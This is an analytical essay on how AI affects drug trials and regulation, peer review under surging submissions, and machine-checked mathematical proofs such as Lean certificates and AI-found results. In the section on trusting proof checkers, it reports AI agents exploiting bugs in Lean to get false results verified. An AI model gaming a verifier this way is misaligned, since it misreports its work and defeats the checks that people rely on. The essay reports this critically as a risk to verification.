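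**Real-time trials.** Companies normally collect and analyse their trial data before sending them to the FDA, so the agency may see an important signal years after it appeared. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that would report agreed signals as they arise: an AstraZeneca trial in a lymphoma and an Amgen trial in lung cancer (FDA, 2026). The agency had already received and checked signals from the AstraZeneca trial, which shows that the connection works. Walsh's 20 to 40 percent saving was a prediction, and would come mainly from removing the pauses between phases.

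The FDA planned to choose participants for a wider pilot in August. Companies and academics had asked it to clarify the aims and set specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. Without such measures, nobody will be able to tell whether the pilot saved time. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that the American lag comes from the regulatory process itself, so using AI to make the FDA more efficient within its present framework cannot remove it. SURPASS, a separate government programme, aims for trials without fixed phases, in which simulations help to plan each change. It was still inviting proposals in the autumn, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026).

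**AI inside the FDA.** More than 80 percent of the agency's staff use generative AI, up from about 1 percent in early 2025, according to Walsh. In early tests, it cut some administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes. Saving ten days would shorten a ten-month review by about 3 percent, and only if the review was waiting for that task. Several employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa, the agency's internal AI tool, invented studies. Reviewers who have to check every citation save less time than the early tests suggest.

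Makary and Walsh have since left the FDA. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority but that outsiders are unsure who is in charge of it.

**AI as evidence.** In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for judging AI models whose output supports a decision about a drug. Under the framework, a company states the question, the model's exact role, and the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The company then tests the model as thoroughly as the risk requires. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model is used alone to decide which patients can safely go home after a dose. That model needs very strong evidence, while a model that only backs up an existing laboratory check needs less.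 The framework doesn't cover drug discovery, so a company can use AI to propose any molecule, and the FDA will judge the molecule by its test results.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* suggests that every requirement should be tied to a specific uncertainty it resolves, a principle that would apply to trials as well. For a near copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory comparison may leave so little doubt that a new trial of effectiveness adds nothing. But an Alzheimer's drug with a mechanism that nobody has tested in people still needs a trial. This rule is better than shortening all trials because it removes the ones that answer no open question.

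**Europe.** European regulators require human checks more explicitly. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency accepted evidence from an AI tool that reads liver biopsies in trials, provided a pathologist verifies each reading. The usual method requires three pathologists to agree, so the tool reduces human work without eliminating it. Draft European rules for drug manufacturing, published in July 2025, would bar generative AI from critical tasks and make trained staff responsible for checking its output in others. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, but exempts AI built solely for scientific research. European rules therefore leave researchers fairly free to use AI to invent drugs, but require human checks where its output could affect patients.

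### What the COVID-19 vaccines skipped and what they kept

These reforms have produced mostly forecasts, but the COVID-19 vaccines are a measured example of the whole path at high speed. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on March 16, and Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech both started their large trials on July 27. The FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on December 11, eleven months after the genome was released.

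Most of the time saved came from waiting less between steps. Companies overlapped phases they would normally have run one after another. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which put money at risk but not patients. The FDA took three weeks to decide on the Pfizer–BioNTech request instead of most of a year. The trials had plenty of volunteers. The work before the trials also drew on years of research into messenger RNA and on studies of related coronaviruses, which had shown researchers how to build a stable version of the protein the vaccines use.

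The companies still ran full-size trials. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people and gave them two doses three weeks apart. The FDA then wanted at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half of the participants. The gap and the follow-up together take almost three months, which is longer than the roughly two months Amodei suggested would have been enough.

Measuring effectiveness meant waiting for trial participants to catch COVID-19. The final analysis used 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. These accumulated within four months because the virus was spreading quickly. At a tenth of the infection rate, the same number of cases would have taken two or three years. The vaccines were close to the best case for Amodei's argument because they had a large effect, a fast outcome and almost unlimited money. Few chronic diseases offer even two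 of these advantages.

The rapid testing missed one harm, a rare inflammation of the heart that mostly affected young men. Doctors linked it to the vaccines in 2021 because they were still watching for harm after approval, when millions of people had been vaccinated. A few more months of follow-up before approval would probably not have revealed it, because about 22,000 vaccinated people were too few to show so rare an effect.

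## Peer review when papers become cheap to produce

Unlike drug approval, peer review rests mostly on fairly recent custom. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Nature* did not require outside review of every article until 1973, and *The Lancet* until 1976. AI has made papers much easier to write, but someone still has to judge them, and most reviewers are volunteers who fit the reading around their jobs.

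### Why reviewers' time runs out

Journals accept submissions year-round. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, a managing editor first checks for plagiarism and similar problems, and a deputy editor then decides whether the paper deserves a closer look. A senior editor who knows the subject either rejects it or sends it to reviewers, whose reports inform the final decision. A rejection before outside review is called a desk rejection.

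A large conference handles all its papers at once. Authors submit by a deadline, several reviewers read each paper, and a committee accepts or rejects it in time for the meeting. Because the date is fixed, an overloaded conference has to find more reviewers or ask each one to do more, whereas a journal can let its queue grow.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, had 19,490 papers and about 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting, or 3.9 reviews per paper. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, report 18,054 reviewers, so each wrote about four reviews on average, with two weeks to finish them. If a careful review takes four hours, which is a guess, the conference used about 303,000 hours of expert time, equivalent to 168 people working full time for a year. The political scientist Paul Musgrave writes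 that a substantial review can take "a couple of hours", which would halve the total.

ICLR has 60,000 submissions for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a theoretical computer science conference that faces the same problem. At 3.9 reviews per paper, ICLR needs about 233,000 reviews. If only the 2026 reviewers did the work, each would have to write 13 reviews in two weeks, which would take 52 hours at four hours per review. To avoid that load, ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers. ICLR reports that about 20 percent of the 2026 papers had no author on its reviewer list, so new submissions don't necessarily bring new reviewers.

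*Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* cites an estimate that automating peer review could free up perhaps $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone. Authors aren't billed for this work, so someone who submits a weak paper bears almost none of the cost, and AI has also reduced the effort of producing the paper.

### A journal that counted

Gartenberg and colleagues edit *Organization Science*, so they could see the papers it rejected as well as those it published. They examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, using Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The journal received 42 percent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so about half of the earlier period falls after the release, and the figure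 may slightly understate the increase that followed it.

The editors scored each paper's abstract from 0 to 100 percent AI. For papers submitted after ChatGPT's release, they found:

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk rejected | Rejected in total | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 84.6% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 79.4% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 87.7% | 5.6% |
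| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

In the last column, mostly AI-written papers were invited to revise about a quarter as often as papers with little AI writing. Light use of AI did no visible harm. Total rejections look similar in the top and bottom rows, but this is partly because about a tenth of the papers in the bottom row had not yet been rejected or invited to revise.

AI writing may not have caused the rejections. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, heavier use of AI no longer predicted rejection. Authors who write weaker papers may use AI more. AI writing increased more at business schools that had responded most strongly to an earlier ranking based on publication counts. Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, wants universities to judge researchers on their best few contributions rather than on how many papers they publish, according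 to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*. He admits that universities count publications partly to avoid biased judgements.

The journal's filter has worked so far, since nearly all the papers it publishes still have low AI scores. To maintain it, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputies handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. About eight of the 412 rejected papers with the highest AI scores later appeared in other journals, none of them selective. That is a tiny share, but it is higher than the share for rejected papers with little AI writing.

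Reviewers use AI too, and more than 30 percent of the journal's recent reviews show some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI-written reviews discussed theory more and data less, covered a narrower range of topics, and were harder to read. Discussing data less is worrying because a flaw in the data can invalidate a paper even if its theory is sound. But the editors measured this by counting words such as "sample" and "experiment", which does not show whether a reviewer's comments were right. AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on decisions, possibly because editors ignored them.

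### What a detector can and can't tell

Pangram classified about 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or roughly 15,900, as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. An independent test found that it mislabels human writing as AI-generated in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged up to 60 human-written ICLR reviews. That is too few to affect the total much, but serious for any reviewer falsely accused of not doing their job. The test also used AI models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to detect.

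A detector assesses only wording, so it cannot detect whether AI ran a paper's statistical analysis. It also cannot distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and had AI write up the notes from one who never opened it. Gartenberg and colleagues would use detector scores to identify papers that editors should examine more closely, but they oppose automatic rejection, partly because authors would learn to evade the detector.

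The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes two ICLR 2026 cases in which people noticed problems without relying on a score. Reviewers of a paper on brain activity found invented references, some with "Jane Doe" as a co-author, and its authors eventually withdrew it. Another paper's authors withdrew it in protest because, they said, reviewers had criticized it for lacking experiments that it contained. In both cases the evidence was a checkable error, which is a better reason to reject a paper or a review than its prose style.

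### Better reports

Reviewers advise authors on how to improve a paper and help editors decide whether to publish it. There is now fairly good evidence that AI can do the first job well.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before they go to a journal. For 134 of its human reviews, covering 124 papers, they had a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair and rated the AI review better every time, Times Higher Education reports. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87 percent of cases, or 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten. King had expected to find a justification for human reviewing and now says the service will have to change what it does.

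Musgrave's main criticism is that the judges never saw the papers. They could tell whether a review was thorough and well organised, but not whether its complaints were true or whether it had missed a fatal flaw. AI models also tend to prefer AI-written text, and the study had no test to separate style from substance. The judges scored the reviews against a fixed list of criteria, but a good human reviewer may skip most of them and concentrate on the one problem that matters. Musgrave had a newer Claude model review the study, and it raised much the same objections. He found the process useful but would not let it replace human judgement.

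These objections are strongest against the 100 percent figure, which came from one AI judging another. The editors' preference is harder to dismiss because they have read many reviews and know what helps, but it comes from only thirty judgements about ten papers. An obvious next test would be to have the editors read the papers first.

King and Worthington worry instead that if everyone follows the same AI reviewing advice, even good advice, papers could converge on the same arguments and conclusions. They cite studies in which AI favours conventional, majority ideas. A bad human reviewer damages one paper at a time, but a widely used model with a slight bias against unusual methods could discourage them across a whole field without any single author noticing.

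### From a helpful report to a correct decision

Deciding what to publish is a harder test, partly because people are not very good at it. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, sent some papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) quotes an assessment that NeurIPS committees did better than random, "but not by a very large margin".

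Yamada and colleagues compared their own AI reviewer with that human baseline. Both scored 66 percent on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on papers that should be accepted and papers that should be rejected. People wrongly rejected 52 percent of good papers and wrongly accepted 17 percent of weak ones. The AI, tested on ICLR papers from 2025, had the reverse error rates, wrongly rejecting 17 percent of good papers and wrongly accepting 52 percent of weak ones.

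The difference matters when papers are cheap. Suppose a conference receives 300 good papers and 700 weak ones, and the next year AI adds another 2,000 weak ones:

| Reviewer | Weak papers submitted | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Weak share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 700 | 144 | 119 | 45% |
| AI | 700 | 249 | 364 | 59% |
| People | 2,700 | 144 | 459 | 76% |
| AI | 2,700 | 249 | 1,404 | 85% |

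Even if human reviewers were no worse than before, the share of weak papers at the conference would rise from less than half to three quarters. Doubling the number of reviewers would shorten the queue but would not lower that share unless each paper also got more readings. The table is too pessimistic in some ways. "Good" here means only that another committee accepted the paper, the human and AI figures come from different conferences, and organisers can set a stricter standard for either kind of reviewer. The *Organization Science* figures also suggest that heavily AI-written papers are easier to reject than ordinary weak ones.

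To test which parts of an AI review predict publication, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o referee 276 finance papers presented at conferences in 2024, then waited two years to see which appeared in the top three finance journals. A paper the model scored one standard deviation higher was 44 percent more likely to be published in one of them. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication. Its scores for originality and significance did not, even though finance editors say that importance often determines their decision. GPT-5 had the same weakness, and so did GPT-4o on 41 accounting papers.

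Only about 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Both models are also more than a year old. The benchmark was the editors' choices, which may differ from what turned out to matter. The result shows that these models' judgments did not match the editors', but it does not show whose were better.

Still, the division looks reasonable for now. Lu and colleagues report that authors and committee members at AAAI-26, another AI conference, rated AI reviews above human ones at finding technical errors. *Ignore the Writing* (2026) proposes building the division into the paper itself. People would judge from a 1,500-word brief whether the work is worth pursuing, AI models would verify an appendix of unlimited length, for example by re-running the analysis, and a paper would have to pass both checks. Re-running an analysis is a much better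 check than a reviewer's quick read of the methods, and in mathematics a computer can sometimes check every step of a proof.

Authors would adapt to the AI reviewer's checks. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues from the replication crisis in psychology and other fields that no small, stable set of signals identifies good science. Once reviewers reward particular signs of rigour, authors work on those signs and neglect other improvements, such as better theory. An automatic check is safest when passing it is the same as being right, as when the code must reproduce the numbers in the paper.

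### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Yamada and colleagues also tested peer review on papers written by their system, the AI Scientist, which chose ideas, ran experiments on a computer and wrote complete manuscripts. People filtered its output for the most promising work but did not edit the papers. The researchers submitted three to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a smaller meeting attached to the main conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones.

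One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two fell short. The team itself judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At that rate, three papers of ordinary workshop quality would have a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance. The experiment therefore shows that AI could produce a paper good enough for a lenient venue when people chose among its attempts. It provides little evidence about whether the finding was valuable or how often the system would succeed unaided.

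The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed peer review, because it did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had standards for disclosing and evaluating it. That was a sensible precaution in 2025, but better papers appeared before the standards did. In August 2026, the computer scientist Uriel Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at the major theory conferences, was becoming more frequent.

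### Is an AI a peer?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches management at the University of Bath, objects to AI reviewers however good their reports are. In Times Higher Education, he argues that a peer is someone who takes part in the same disputes as the author and cares how they turn out. An AI has no stake in those disputes and, as DeBardeleben also argues, loses nothing by being wrong. Authors may put less effort into answering a critic they cannot really persuade, so their papers may improve less. If an AI report determines whether a paper is published, it is also unclear whether the editor, the publisher or the software company should be responsible for the decision.

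Some of this describes peer review at its best more than how it usually works. An anonymous reviewer with four papers to read in a fortnight may not care much either, and risks little public embarrassment. Responsibility is also easier to assign than Bhardwaj suggests, because an editor can sign the decision no matter who or what wrote the reports. He is right that the boundary blurs in practice. A reviewer who submits an AI draft with few changes has taken responsibility for a judgement they may not have made, and automation bias makes that more likely.

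Bhardwaj's better argument is that when a journal accepts a paper, a research community is deciding that the work deserves its attention, and the members of that community should make that choice. This supports having people make the final decision. It gives much less reason to have them check references and sample sizes, and Bhardwaj himself would let AI help with "the paperwork". He also defends some delays, such as when a reviewer is late because they are unsure.

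### What the new rules ration

**Disclosure** is meant to tell readers how a paper was produced, but it doesn't change the number of papers, as Gartenberg and colleagues point out. The rules for reviewers vary even within a field. Lu and colleagues report that the *Journal of Finance* lets reviewers draft reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable, while *Contemporary Accounting Research* bans the tools altogether. Such rules depend largely on honesty.

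**Submission limits** cap how many papers each author can submit. ICLR 2027 allows at most 20, and AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, allows 12. The ICLR cap can have little direct effect, because fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded it the year before. A second ICLR rule has a larger effect. It allows each author only one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. In 2026, about 20 percent of papers had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40 percent of those papers came from people who had submitted several of them. Refusing all the papers in that 40 percent would have cut total submissions by 8 percent.

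The early result is discouraging because submissions tripled despite the limits, although they might have grown even more without them. ICLR also admits that the one-paper rule will hurt some good researchers from other fields, and that it lets qualified reviewers gain authorship of work they did not do by lending their names to it.

**Preprint servers**, which post papers before peer review, limit which papers they post. In October 2025 arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, stopped accepting computer science surveys and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. This reduces the work of arXiv's volunteer moderators but adds to that of peer reviewers, who are already short of time, because these papers must now be reviewed before they can be posted.

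**Fees** would ration peer review by ability to pay. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest charges that rise with the number of papers an author has under review at once, which would not affect most authors. They worry about researchers with few resources, however, and offer the idea only for discussion.

STOC, the theory conference, has gone furthest. Its 2027 edition limits each author to five papers, shows reviewers the authors' names and posts every submission publicly. It also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which an author explains the work, its context and what is new. The organisers worry that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and then give talks at which they cannot answer basic questions. Public, named submissions put authors' reputations at risk. The video takes time to make, and makes it harder for authors to submit work they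 cannot explain. An author could read out a script written by AI, but would at least have to learn what was in it.

Publishing the submissions also lets reviewers give them to AI tools without breaching confidentiality. This is risky when the submissions name their authors. Lu and colleagues cite research in which some AI models rated papers higher when the papers were attributed to prominent authors or institutions, so STOC's reviewers would do well to remove the names before using a model to assess a submission.

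STOC reports that the public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had thought reasonable to expect. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours. STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, but even then it will be hard to tell which rule helped, because the conference introduced them all in the same year.

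## Mathematics: what people still do when a computer checks the proof

No regulator has to approve a theorem, and testing one requires no patients or laboratory equipment. Anyone can use a result as soon as other mathematicians accept the proof. Any remaining delays must therefore come from checking proofs, understanding them, or deciding which ones deserve attention.

### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

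In 1611, Johannes Kepler guessed that equal balls cannot fill space more densely than they do in a grocer's pyramid of oranges, where they take up about 74 percent of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998. He had reduced the problem to thousands of cases and used a computer to rule them out, so the proof ran to about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years, they were 99 percent certain that the proof was right, but they could not certify the calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

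In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that mathematicians then debated for years whether a proof that no person can check in full is a proof. But human readers had missed a flaw in an earlier proof of the same theorem. Alfred Kempe published that short, readable proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later.

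In 2003, Hales responded to his referees by starting a project to have a computer check the whole proof, including the written part. He and 21 co-authors finished in August 2014, 16 years after the announcement. They found and repaired errors in the original proof. They also reorganised the argument to make it easier to formalise, so the proof that the computer checked was not the text the referees had read.

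### What Lean checks

Most projects of this kind now use Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few logical axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result does not depend on who or what found the proof, so an unreliable AI can safely try millions of steps.

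The kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the standard library defines division by zero as zero. These conventions are consistent, but they make it easy to write a careless statement and prove something other than what was intended. For example, one can prove in Lean that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n.

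Somebody therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released a Lean certificate for every result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Anyone checking the translation had twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Having people with no stake in the proof write the statement beforehand is safer still. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, did this for the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before anyone had proved it.

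A certificate for a theorem also doesn't certify the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

ChatGPT was asked for a Lean version of a proof that wrongly factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). It used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

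Formalising and verifying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours after an 88-hour search, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code and the paper use different arguments in places. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code needs five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore stands, but mathematicians who study the paper to understand the proof are reading an argument that the Lean check does not cover.

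Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate all ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. That result covers every possible ambiguous text, and a particular paper may be much easier to translate. When they asked ChatGPT about the lemma in question, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes. Machines can evidently help with this check too, provided someone thinks to request it.

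### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, all lie on a single line. This would limit how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no traditional paper.

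The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, announced that it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Checkers can compare versions of the kernel that programmers have written in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A 76,000-line version of the proof followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who is not at Anthropic, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

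It took one day to establish that the proof was correct. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, the mathematician David Manderscheid still calls it "claimed" and expects a long wait before mathematicians can be satisfied that it is correct, because it is roughly 250,000 pages long.

His page count is a better guide to how long people would need to understand the proof. At ten pages a day and 250 working days a year, reading it would take a century. With the same number of lines per page, the 76,000-line version is about 1,100 pages and would take five months. Ten pages a day is optimistic for code, and a reader could finish without knowing why the theorem is true. Still, cutting the proof to less than a two-hundredth of its length within five days helped human readers more than the certificate did.

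Without a certificate, readers are in the same position as Hales's referees. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence half of another famous problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. The proof is 1,147 pages long, less than half a percent of the length of the first Riemann proof.

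### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 open problems. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

That announcement says that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the share given in the repository is about 42 percent of the main results. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 162 verified papers, which is 44 percent of the families but only 22 percent of the manuscripts. The 42 and 44 percent figures roughly agree if each family has one main result.

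A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

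thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. The three share one error, so they count as one piece of evidence for Lean rather than three, and an error placed at random would probably have landed in that group anyway. A better reason to trust the verified results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

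The rest were checked by whichever mathematicians happened to look at them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant, only one of them verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found it overwhelming just to read the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have taken the company little effort and shown readers where to start.

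Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Héctor Pasten in Chile thought the ones he read cited other people's work better than before. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors that could be serious.

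People can still check results carefully one at a time. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, by Bañuelos, reports that in May nine mathematicians verified an OpenAI model's disproof of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane, and that one mathematician sharpened the result the same day. The article also reports that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found in September. OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture. Kogler posted his paper four hours later and says it is much better.

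If each of the 372 families needed two people for ten days, the total would be 7,440 working days, or about 30 years of one person's work. Finding the results took the equivalent of 1,116 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 47 days, not counting the problems the model failed to solve. The estimate of human time is rough because Kogler was hurrying and knew the subject, and some results deserve much less attention than others.

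Readers also have to guess which results will still matter by the time they finish reading them. The October batch included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip near the edge of the region where they could lie. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that it would have earned a human a Fields Medal. Six weeks later, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded that result, although the earlier proof's methods may still be worth learning.

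### Whether an unread proof is a proof

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proof is a social process in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the argument, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. In a 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton conclude that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof.

They begin with definitions. Euler's formula relates the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides:

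V − E + F = 2

Euler's formula for polyhedra, vertices − edges + faces = 2, holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hole sealed inside it gives 4. Euler had no definition that excluded these solids, and mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on one. An AI system could likewise prove a theorem about the wrong objects. This is a real risk, but people also make this mistake without computers, as Euler did. If the definition is written in Lean, a reader can at least check whether it includes the picture frame. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, whose terms mathematicians have agreed on for more than a century, and greater for an obscure problem that few people have ever stated carefully.

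DeMillo and Lipton next object that somebody has to check the proof checker. They list what a reader must trust, including the AI's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel and the software under it. The kernel belongs on that list, but the AI's reasoning doesn't, because the kernel tests the finished proof however the AI arrived at it. They report that in the summer of 2026 AI agents exploited bugs in Lean to get false results verified, including a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that an independent checker also missed the errors. Two checkers are therefore less independent than they look. DeMillo and Lipton also warn that one false lemma in a shared library would let anyone prove anything.

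But when programmers fix a bug in the kernel, they can recheck every old proof, whereas nobody could have asked Hales's referees to start again. Experience with software also suggests that verification removes most errors, even when it cannot guarantee perfection. In 2011, researchers fed random programs to several C compilers, which translate code for a processor to run, and found errors in every one. In CompCert, which its makers had partly verified, the errors were in the unverified parts.

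DeMillo and Lipton finally ask what use an unreadable proof would be even if it were perfect. They write that a verified proof conveys a single bit of information. For the Riemann hypothesis, that bit is very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but his proof that it never errs assumed a generalised version of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude also proved that version, so Miller's result now holds unconditionally. Drawing that conclusion required someone to understand Miller's proof but not the new one.

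Their argument about mathematicians' attention is much stronger. A company that posts hundreds of proofs has no right to expect mathematicians to read them, and whoever produces a result is responsible for showing that it matters. They are also right that even a failed proof can be valuable if people read it. Kempe's flawed argument, for example, contained a method that Appel and Haken later relied on.

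### Errors in ordinary papers

Few mathematicians write their papers in Lean, but many now ask an AI model to look for mistakes before they post a draft. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) how he and four colleagues tried to measure the effect. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for counterexamples, then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

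| Worst problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors were found in 39 papers in the first group and two in the second. At the earlier rate, the second group would have had about eight such papers, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been around 1 percent. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but two papers are too few to show how far the rate really fell.

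Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. If they used a similar model, the errors left are the ones it misses, so the papers seem to have fewer errors than they do. Gehrunger also warns that models may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI wrote, and more than a quarter of recent arXiv papers acknowledge using AI. The method cannot detect a bad proof of a true theorem, because there is no counterexample to find. Still, a counterexample is a good output to get from an AI, since an author can usually confirm it without trusting the model.

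### Making the proofs readable

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has built a website where people can post AI-generated proofs for others to correct, simplify and eventually certify. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes recording these contributions separately, so that a person who turns fifty pages of machine output into a clear five-page argument gets credit. Trombetti has posted several AI-generated solutions to algebra problems without checking every detail, which he says is partly the point of the experiment. The site therefore has the same difficulty as peer review, because a proof posted in minutes takes days to check. Requiring a Lean proof with each submission would free volunteers to work on the explanation. STOC, the computer science conference, instead makes authors explain their own papers on video.

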